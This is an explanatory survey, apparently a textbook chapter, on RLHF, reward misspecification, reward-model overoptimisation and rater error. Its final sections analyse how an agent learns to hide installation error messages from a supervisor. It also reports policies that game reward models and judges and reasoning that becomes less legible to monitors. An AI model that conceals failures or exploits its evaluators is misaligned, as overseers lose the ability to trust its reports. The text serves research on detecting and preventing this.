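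Mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning reduced the drops in score on all four tests without lowering raters' preference for the model. On HellaSwag the model then scored above GPT-3, though it still scored below GPT-3 on the other three. A larger KL penalty worked less well, because it cut the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD. The whole procedure took relatively little computation. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total computation), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

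### Repairing a written reward

Developers can keep a written reward and use human feedback to learn a correction to it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, ITERS, which suits a designer who has most of the reward right but has left something out.

The agent first trains for a while on the written reward. The user then watches the episodes that scored highest, which is where reward hacking should show up, and marks any stretch of bad behaviour. The user can also explain the mark by pointing to a feature of the situation, to the actions taken, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". ITERS keeps the part that the explanation picks out, randomises everything else and so turns one marked stretch into 10,000 similar examples. A neural network learns from these to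 predict how often the user would have marked a given stretch. Training then resumes with a corrected reward:

corrected reward = written reward − w × predicted number of marks

The weight w sets how strongly the feedback counts. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied or a fixed number of rounds has passed. The penalty grows for behaviour that the user keeps marking.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three rewards with something missing:

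| Task | What the written reward left out | Average number of marked stretches |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal on a 5 × 5 grid | Any cost for turning | 3 |
| Managing a shop's stock | The cost of deliveries | 4.34 |
| Driving on a highway | Any cost for changing lanes | 123.33 |

On the grid, each step forward lost the agent 1 point and reaching the goal earned 1, while turning had no penalty. The agent learned to turn on the spot and never moved forward. Three feedback marks were enough to correct it, because the fault was always four turns in a row. The driving agent could weave between lanes in many ways, so it needed far more marks. With well-chosen weights, ITERS matched agents trained on the complete reward on the first two tasks and brought lane changes down to the same level on the third. Doubling the best feedback weight on the grid slowed learning, perhaps because the penalty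 began to fall on good moves as well.

All the feedback came from a program that marked exactly the behaviour the researchers had specified in advance. Anyone who can specify the behaviour that precisely could add the penalty to the reward by hand. The tests therefore show that the correction works when the feedback is accurate. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether real users would spot the fault and explain it correctly, and they leave that to a future user study.

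### Automatic checks and AI feedback

By 2026, RLHF was one source of reward among several. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, still presents it as the step after supervised fine-tuning. But for mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on automatic checks, which can score huge numbers of outputs without anyone reading them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, credit training with such checks for substantial improvements in reasoning.

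A common training method for these tasks, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same problem several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt then counts as +1.73 and each of the others as −0.58, so training makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from them. So an automatic check can be perfectly accurate and still give too sparse a reward, like the score in Enduro.

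Automatic checks are written rewards, and their success is compatible with the argument for RLHF because they work where people can state in advance what counts as success. As Yang and colleagues point out, human influence remains in the answer or the tests attached to each problem. In RLHF, people's judgments train a reusable evaluator, which can score an essay or a piece of advice for which nobody has written an answer key.

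Tests avoid the inconsistency of human raters, but they can also misstate what people want, because the people who write them make mistakes. A test that looks for one exact error message will fail a program that does everything its user asked but words the message differently. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, and found in February 2026 that some of its tests reject correct solutions. Those tests are used to grade models, but a policy trained on similar ones would lose reward for correct work. Code can also pass every test and still fail on a case that none of them covers.

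AI feedback is a middle option between human raters and automatic checks. A language model judges the outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. It can handle open-ended work and costs much less than a human rater, an advantage that grows as models produce longer chains of reasoning to read. Some methods use no separate judge and reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer on repeated attempts. Yang and colleagues warn that the less such rewards depend on independent evidence, the easier they are to exploit and the more prone they are to shared errors. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer on every attempt, a reward for agreement will reinforce that answer.

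Whether a learned or a written reward works better depends on the task. An automatic check is hard to beat for a sum with a known answer, but no hand-written program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful. Many jobs have both kinds of requirement. Code, for example, should pass its tests and be readable to the people who maintain it.

### Does RLHF solve reward specification?

AI safety researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Some think that RLHF solves most of the problem of specifying a reward, at least for work that people can judge. Their favourite example is the backflip, whose reward was very hard to write but took under an hour to teach. They also point out that RLHF has taught chatbots to be roughly polite, although politeness is complicated and easy to get wrong, and nobody has a formula for it. On this view, the remaining difficulties are tasks that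 people cannot evaluate and policies that exploit errors in the reward.

Critics reply that RLHF moves the problem without solving it. Developers reward what people approve of, but RLHF gives them no method for making sure that people approve of the right things. The critics also don't think the idea is new. Trainers have long rewarded animals for behaviour they like, and a person pressing a reward button was an early example of how a capable AI system might go wrong. A policy can earn approval by deceiving the person who gives it, as a simulated robot hand did when it only appeared to grasp a ball. The critics add that the reward model only roughly approximates that approval. They also object to counting the backflip as a solved specification problem, because by that standard any new ability would count, including a larger model becoming better at imitating a politician.

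A more modest defence avoids most of these objections. Developers can train harder on a learned reward than on earlier written rewards before the results get worse, which would be progress even if every learned reward eventually fails. The ROUGE experiment supports this claim quite directly, since optimising the reward models kept improving summaries after optimising ROUGE had begun to make them worse. It doesn't support the stronger claim that learned rewards never fail, because Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models also failed when they optimised hard enough.

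Critics can grant that a learned reward probably beats a hard-coded one and still doubt that this matters much, because a reward that fails later may still fail before the point where safety depends on it. For defenders of the modest claim, the threshold is a reward good enough to train AI systems that could do most of the research on making later systems safe. The robot tasks and the summaries are far easier than that research, so results on them can't settle whether RLHF would reach the threshold.

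The two sides also differ over how far people's judgments can improve. Those who work on RLHF say that getting people to reward the right thing is most of the task, and they are especially hopeful about models that help people evaluate difficult outputs. Critics agree that better feedback is worth having, but doubt whether methods that improve it for today's models will keep working for much more capable ones.

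## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against the reward model?

The reward models that outperformed ROUGE in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment also failed when the researchers optimised against them hard enough. This is called *overoptimisation*, which means training past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better outputs. It can happen even if the people who supply the comparisons never make a mistake, because the reward model's own error, r̂ − h, is enough to cause it.

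### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model's scores are fairly reliable on outputs like those in its training comparisons, because training corrected its mistakes there. On very different outputs it has to extrapolate, and no comparison has corrected its wrong guesses. Optimisation changes which outputs the policy produces, and Liu and colleagues point out that good predictions on the training data don't guarantee good behaviour on the new outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives a 2026 example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such an error does little harm while apologies are rare, but training the policy on the scores makes apologies common.

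Selecting for a high score also favours overestimated outputs, even when all of them look familiar. Suppose that each score is the output's true value plus a random error, and that the errors are independent of the values and both follow a bell curve around zero. An output with score r̂ then has an expected true value of

r̂ × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, an output that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. The policy keeps improving, but by less than its score suggests. The true value falls as the score rises only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring outputs than elsewhere.

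*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how this can happen with only three possible outputs. The reward is again a mixture of true acceptability q and a spurious feature s, this time with α = 0.6:

| Output | Probability under the reference policy | q | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad but showy | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

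On the reference policy's outputs this reward looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability. Its one serious error concerns an output that hardly ever appears. Applying the exact solution of the KL objective at different values of λ gives:

| λ | Share of the showy output | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
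| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces mediocre outputs with good ones. Once the mediocre outputs are gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace good outputs with showy ones. The showy output's reward is only 0.02 higher, but the formula divides that difference by λ before taking the exponential, so at λ = 0.005 its odds relative to the good output rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. By then RLHF has made the policy less acceptable than it was before training, but this decline is not visible in the average reward.

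A real language model can produce a vast range of outputs, and optimising against a reward model can lead to very strange ones. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that a top-ranked reward model gave random gibberish low scores but scored gibberish produced by optimisation above GPT-5's answers.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation takes many human judgments, because someone has to grade the policy at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human graders with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as the better one, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs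 for testing. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and graded the results with the gold model. Because the gold scores are correct by definition in this experiment, any gap between the two scores is due to error in the proxy.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n there is a formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs gives d = 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The gold reward, set to zero for the starting policy, followed two curves:

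best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and on the method. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Gao and colleagues found the curves by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for it than a fit to data already collected.

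If a = 1 and b = 0.1 for best-of-n, the first unit of d raises the gold reward by 0.9, and the fifth raises it by only 0.1. The reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 the gain has fallen to zero, and any further optimisation makes the outputs worse than the starting policy's. In general, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. These numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, since reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion candidates for each answer.

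The curve for reinforcement learning has a longer tail. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to zero at d = 7.4, e times as far as the peak. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so d is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy's score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

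Larger proxies did better, and b fell smoothly as they grew. Policy size made surprisingly little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks often exploited a wrong reward more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence that language models are exempt from this pattern.

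All the models in the experiment came from the GPT-3 family, including the proxy and the model whose judgements it was trained to imitate. Imitating a related model may be easier than imitating people, in which case the results are too optimistic. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be correlated. They also didn't expect their policies to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they caution against extrapolating the curves to policies that are.

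Later papers found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on scores from written rubrics. In its medical experiment, a separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the rubric score used for training climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

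### Length bias

Reward models often learn to favour long answers. If the longer answer in a comparison is usually the better one, perhaps because it covers more, a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices from length alone. A policy trained on its scores then learns to write long answers. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred a short one.

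They describe two ways this can happen. Length may be a sign of quality throughout the training set but not at lengths the raters never saw. Training then improves the answers at first and later makes them worse. Alternatively, length and quality may be correlated only because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Rewarding length then achieves nothing from the start, because padding an answer adds no information. In both cases, the raters have judged every pair of answers correctly.

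*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for length in the training objective. The correction changed how much quality the policy gained at a given distance from the reference policy, but it did not relieve overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Length is one of many features that a policy can exploit, and removing it leaves the others, such as the repetition and exaggerated style that Liu and colleagues also list. In the same experiments, smaller models relied more on length, as did models that had to stay closer to the reference policy. A tight KL limit may therefore encourage the crudest shortcuts, since they need the least change from the reference policy.

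### Staying close and stopping early

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats limiting how far the policy moves as a central remedy. The KL penalty does this and works well in the three-output example, where the policy is much better than the reference policy at λ = 0.05 but much worse at λ = 0.005.

Gao and colleagues had less success with the KL penalty. They ran most of their reinforcement learning without one, then tried several penalty strengths. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty did raise the proxy's score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two. It also made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Still, it suggests that a penalty on distance mainly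 controls how far the policy moves, and does little to steer it towards better outputs.

With both remedies, developers must decide where to stop. In the three-output example, λ = 0.1 is safe but gives less improvement than 0.05, and nobody could work out the better value from the rewards alone. The reward model's score doesn't help, because it keeps rising after the policy's true quality has peaked. Developers need a better measure, such as new human judgments of the policy at intervals during training. Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that training on misspecified rewards can make a model's written reasoning less informative to a monitor, so reading that reasoning may not reveal the problem.

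Stopping optimisation when true performance peaks does not correct the reward model's errors. Performance can improve beyond that peak only if the reward model improves.

### Fresh comparisons

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the new policy's outputs corrects the errors that the policy is exploiting. In the three-output example, about 20 of 1,000 random pairs from the reference policy would compare the showy output with the good one, while about 430 of 1,000 would do so from the policy at λ = 0.005. Raters who judge correctly would prefer the good output each time, so the retrained reward model would almost certainly learn to score it higher.

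Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much this could help. If developers cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula becomes

gold reward = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term adds b·d·log k to the final reward. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 2.30, and each further doubling of the number of rounds would add another 0.94. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The pattern can't hold for ever, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. The formula also leaves a unchanged, so new rounds would not recover what the policy loses to random error in the scores.

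*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in a simulation, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and overoptimisation never disappeared. The most robust approach was to start every round from the original policy, which discards any bad behaviour learned in earlier rounds but also some useful progress.

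### Ensembles

Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by taking the average or the lowest. An output that exploits a quirk of one model should then do badly with the others. How well this works depends on how many errors the models share. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation c, the average of k models has an error variance of

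c + (1 − c)/k

Five models with independent errors cut the variance to 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models cut it only to 0.6, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.5.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argued for ensembles on the basis of Gao and colleagues' synthetic set-up. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human comparisons, was more cautious. It found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, but also examined several real hacks that they did not prevent. This is partly because developers usually build all the members of an ensemble from one pretrained language model. Training each member differently on the comparisons can reveal uncertainty that comes from having few comparisons, but every member still lacks whatever the pretrained model failed to represent. *Helping or Herding?* therefore also studied ensembles whose members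 were pretrained separately.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported a similar outcome with language models as judges. It trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using the judges' evaluations as the reward. With a single judge, accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had found answers that fooled every judge.

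### What more labels can cure

More comparisons help if they are new. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved with more. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, while training once on four times as many raised it substantially.

The returns from adding comparisons diminish very quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach by best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. That peak grew roughly in line with √(log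 M). If the pattern continued, a second gain of the same size would require increasing M to about 1.2 billion.

A simple model explains why growth might be so slow. Suppose that the true values of outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m random outputs is then about σ√(2 log m) better than average when m is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs, and they carry no information about the rest. So no method, however clever, can use them to do better than picking the best of those 2M. The KL divergence K sets a second limit, and together they give

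average gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once it is the larger one, only more comparisons can. Developers should therefore let the policy move further when they have more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

The exact formula is less certain than the slowdown. In most of Aouad and colleagues' tests, log M fitted the results almost as well as √(log M), and if growth follows log M, 150 million comparisons would be enough for the second improvement. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. Aouad and colleagues also selected among sampled outputs or reweighted them without training a policy, so they didn't test what happens when a policy moves far from its starting point.

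For some errors, which comparisons developers collect matters more than how many. A reward model that scores apologies too highly needs training on comparisons in which apologetic answers lose to better ones, and more pairs from the reference policy would supply these only slowly, if at all. Labels are also of limited use when the reward model is too small to represent the preferences they record. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger proxy reward models generally improved faster as the data grew.

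Careful labelling matters less than one might expect when the mistakes are random. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, and the peak reward still grew in much the same way. Random mistakes cancel out over many comparisons, but mistakes that the raters share do not.

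## What does RLHF reward when supervisors are mistaken?

A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Its own error, r̂ − h, would be zero, and training would push the policy towards what the raters judge to be good (h), even where that differs from what is good (u). The harm depends on how often raters are wrong and, even more, on whether they tend to err in the same direction.

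### How well do raters judge?

Developers usually report how often raters agree with each other. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues measured 77% in a second group hired without a screening test. If every comparison has a right answer and raters err independently, 73% agreement means each rater is right about 84% of the time, because two raters agree when both are right (0.84²) or both are wrong (0.16²). But the agreement rate can't show whether the errors are independent, because raters who share a false belief will agree on the same wrong answer.

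Stiennon and colleagues compared their raters' judgments with those of the researchers who ran the project. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs of summaries, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The average was 73%, about the same as the researchers' agreement with each other, so matching a researcher's opinion is a poor test of whether a rater is correct.

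Raters look worse on tasks where someone can count the errors they miss. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites two experiments from 2022. Saunders and colleagues found that people missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time to check them. Perry and colleagues found that people overlooked security vulnerabilities introduced by AI coding assistants.

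People may also hold their preferences only weakly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people recruited online to compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as if the person had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

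Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu's experiment suggests that many choices between chatbot answers rest on preferences too weak for people to recognise later. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because rating platforms record a choice when the rater makes it and have no reason to swap the answers afterwards. A more direct sign of unreliable labels is that Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

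Some raters don't judge the outputs at all. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Some of these projects employ more than ten thousand people. Internal rules forbid AI-detection software as unreliable, so reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Cox relies on internal documents and a few anonymous accounts, which don't show what share of ratings is affected.

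### Why shared mistakes survive averaging

The contractor who picked the worst answers doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A with probability p, and that random mistakes or scattered sabotage reverse a share ε of the labels. Then A wins with probability

p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

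If p is 75% and a sixth of the labels are reversed, A still wins 67% of the time. The reward gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.69, but A stays ahead, as it would for any ε below a half. Developers could restore the original policy by lowering λ from 1 to 0.63. Random mistakes also make the estimated gap less precise, but more labels fix that.

More labels don't help when most raters make the same mistake. Suppose that 60% of the people from whom developers draw raters believe a popular misconception, so that each rater has only a 40% chance of preferring the correct answer. Polling more raters and taking the majority's choice then makes the result worse:

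| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In general, the average of M independent judgments of an output is

u + b + noise, where the noise has variance v/M

Here b is the average error in the whole pool of raters and v measures how much individual judgments vary. Collecting more judgments reduces the noise but does not change b. In the example, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in favour of the misconception, and extra comparisons only bring its estimate closer to 0.41. Strong optimisation then makes the model repeat the misconception almost every time, even though only a modest majority of judgments favoured it. The same thing happens when raters disagree about taste.

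An error that raters share is harmless if it is the same for every answer to a prompt, because RLHF uses only the differences between scores. Raters who overrate all answers about tax law by the same amount will still rank them correctly. Shared errors do harm when they favour one kind of answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of raters who must choose text that satisfies certain constraints, and who may come to prefer evasive answers with little content. Contractors who secretly consult the same chatbot could also all repeat its errors. Their labels might then do more damage than the saboteur's, even if each label were more accurate.

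Real raters probably make both independent and shared mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to 81% if the raters' errors had been independent and the pairs equally difficult. Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could differences in difficulty between pairs and disagreements among the researchers.

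To test the effect of bad labels, Wu trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Randomly reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it in a model with 2 billion took 33%. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. Since random errors shrink the gap without changing which answer scores higher, this is compatible with Aouad and colleagues' finding that reward models tolerate a lot of random noise.

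When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were most clear-cut, the reward model kept most of what it had learned, but reversing the 30% on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. Mistakes that cluster on close calls can therefore do far more harm than the same number of mistakes on clear-cut pairs. It is less certain that human mistakes cluster there, because Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to swap comes from language models acting as judges.

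Wu told fifteen of those models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when the experimenter reported their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with language models may therefore replace one shared error with another, a tendency to yield to pressure.

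### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues call a problem with RLHF *tractable* if improved methods could address it within RLHF, and *fundamental* if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They classify carelessness, harmful biases, sabotage by individual raters and missing information as tractable. Developers can't eliminate careless mistakes, but they can reduce them, for instance by not paying raters per comparison, since paying that way encourages raters to cut corners.

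Casper and colleagues class two problems with raters' judgment as fundamental. People judge difficult tasks poorly even with full information and plenty of time, and a policy can gain reward by misleading them. Casper and colleagues expect the first problem to be especially severe with systems that outperform people, because nobody knows how to model the mistakes people will make about such systems. They also class the overoptimisation of an imperfect reward model as fundamental.

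Casper and colleagues describe the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and it is softest when supervisors lack information. A second camera would have shown that the robot hand only appeared to grasp the ball. But a supervisor who has ten minutes to read the complete record of a long task is little better off than one who never received it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that limits on time and attention can have this effect, which brings a problem they class as tractable close to the fundamental problem of tasks that are too hard to judge.

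The format of the feedback can make an evaluator's mistakes more harmful. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Another is worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. The better kind loses 60% of its comparisons with the other, so the reward model gives it the lower score. If the same evaluator had given numerical ratings instead, the better kind would have averaged 4 and the other 1.

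Grading the finished policy may not expose such mistakes. Casper and colleagues point out that developers normally evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people if they approve of the results. Errors in training and evaluation are then correlated, and new raters who share a common misconception will give good marks to a policy that exploits it.

### When people see only part of what happened

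Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when supervisors reason sensibly but lack information. The policy sees everything, while the supervisor sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Write s for what really happened and o(s) for what the supervisor sees. The supervisor gives each possible course of events s′ a probability B(s′ | o(s)) and judges by the average value of the possibilities:

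h(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · u(s′), summed over every s′

Two courses of events that look the same to the supervisor get the same score h, however much their true values differ. The supervisor's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with h as the hidden score. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the supervisor had seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns h, up to a constant, and trains the policy to maximize it.

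The supervisor overestimates an outcome when h is above u and underestimates it when h is below u. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best is not actually the best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy. For the equation to hold, it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

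In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better and causes larger overestimates. The term refers to the effect on the supervisor's beliefs and doesn't require the policy to intend anything. In the second case, *overjustification*, the policy reduces underestimates but achieves less true value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

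### A hidden error message

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns a reward of 1. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also discard any error message by adding a few characters to the command. Hiding a failure subtracts a further r, because the user dislikes it.

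The supervisor sees only the log. If it shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − r. The supervisor's *suspicion* is the probability they give to a hidden failure. A quiet log therefore appears to be worth

1 − (5 + r) × suspicion

A visible failure is worth −4 and looks like −4. So hiding failures pays whenever the quiet log looks better than −4, which is when

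suspicion < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the supervisor has to be more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure before RLHF stops favouring concealment. If they dislike hidden failures more, so that r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated this example, the policy changed its behaviour at exactly the predicted threshold.

The next table gives the true and apparent value of each policy in two of the paper's cases, both with r = 1. In case 1, the installation succeeds half the time and the supervisor's suspicion is 50%. In case 2, it succeeds 10% of the time and the suspicion is 90%.

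| Policy | Case 1: true value | Case 1: apparent value | Case 2: true value | Case 2: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the best policy is to try the installation and show any errors, but hiding them looks better by a full point. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide them, which is deceptive inflation. In case 2, the agent should stop after installing the driver, because the next installation will almost certainly fail. But if it stops, a suspicious supervisor takes the quiet log as evidence of a hidden failure. RLHF therefore leads to overjustification, in which the agent attempts the installation openly and usually fails, just to show that it is hiding nothing.

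Greater suspicion fixes the first problem but causes the second. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, stopping is the best policy, and RLHF does not lead to it at any level of suspicion. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because it looks the same when it fails and much better when it succeeds.

New feedback could help in case 1. If supervisors discovered that the policy hides errors, they would become more suspicious, and RLHF would stop rewarding concealment once their suspicion passed 83%. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the supervisor knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. In practice, supervisors rate outputs partly to find out how the policy behaves.

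The theorem depends on other idealisations: the same events always produce the same observation, comparisons are unlimited, and the policy is fully optimised. It also assumes a supervisor who calculates expected values over every possible course of events, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider their model of the supervisor optimistic and expect the practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem describes what goes wrong when the best-looking policy isn't the best one, but not how often that happens. Only experiments on trained models can measure whether they mislead people.

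### Correcting for what people could not see

If developers knew what supervisors believe on seeing each observation, they could train the reward model to predict choices from those beliefs, and so try to recover u, the true value, from judgments based on h. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated supervisor whose beliefs they knew exactly. They used the two cases above and two from a similar example, in which a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the user would rather not read. Standard RLHF selected the wrong policy in all four cases. The corrected version selected the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

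In case 1 the agent still hid errors, because even perfect knowledge of the supervisor's beliefs can leave the true values undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages, so the feedback reveals only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by the supervisor's beliefs. Suppose the supervisor considers them equally likely. The true values are both 11, but −89 for a success with errors shown and 111 for one with errors hidden would give the same average. Both sets of values fit every comparison perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind could never rule out the second set, which would teach the agent to hide errors.

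Sometimes the feedback does determine the true values, as in the example with the long log. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, small mistakes about the supervisor's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned values. But developers would still need a reasonable description of those beliefs, which differ from person to person. In a complex task, people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect about the few features that matter to them.

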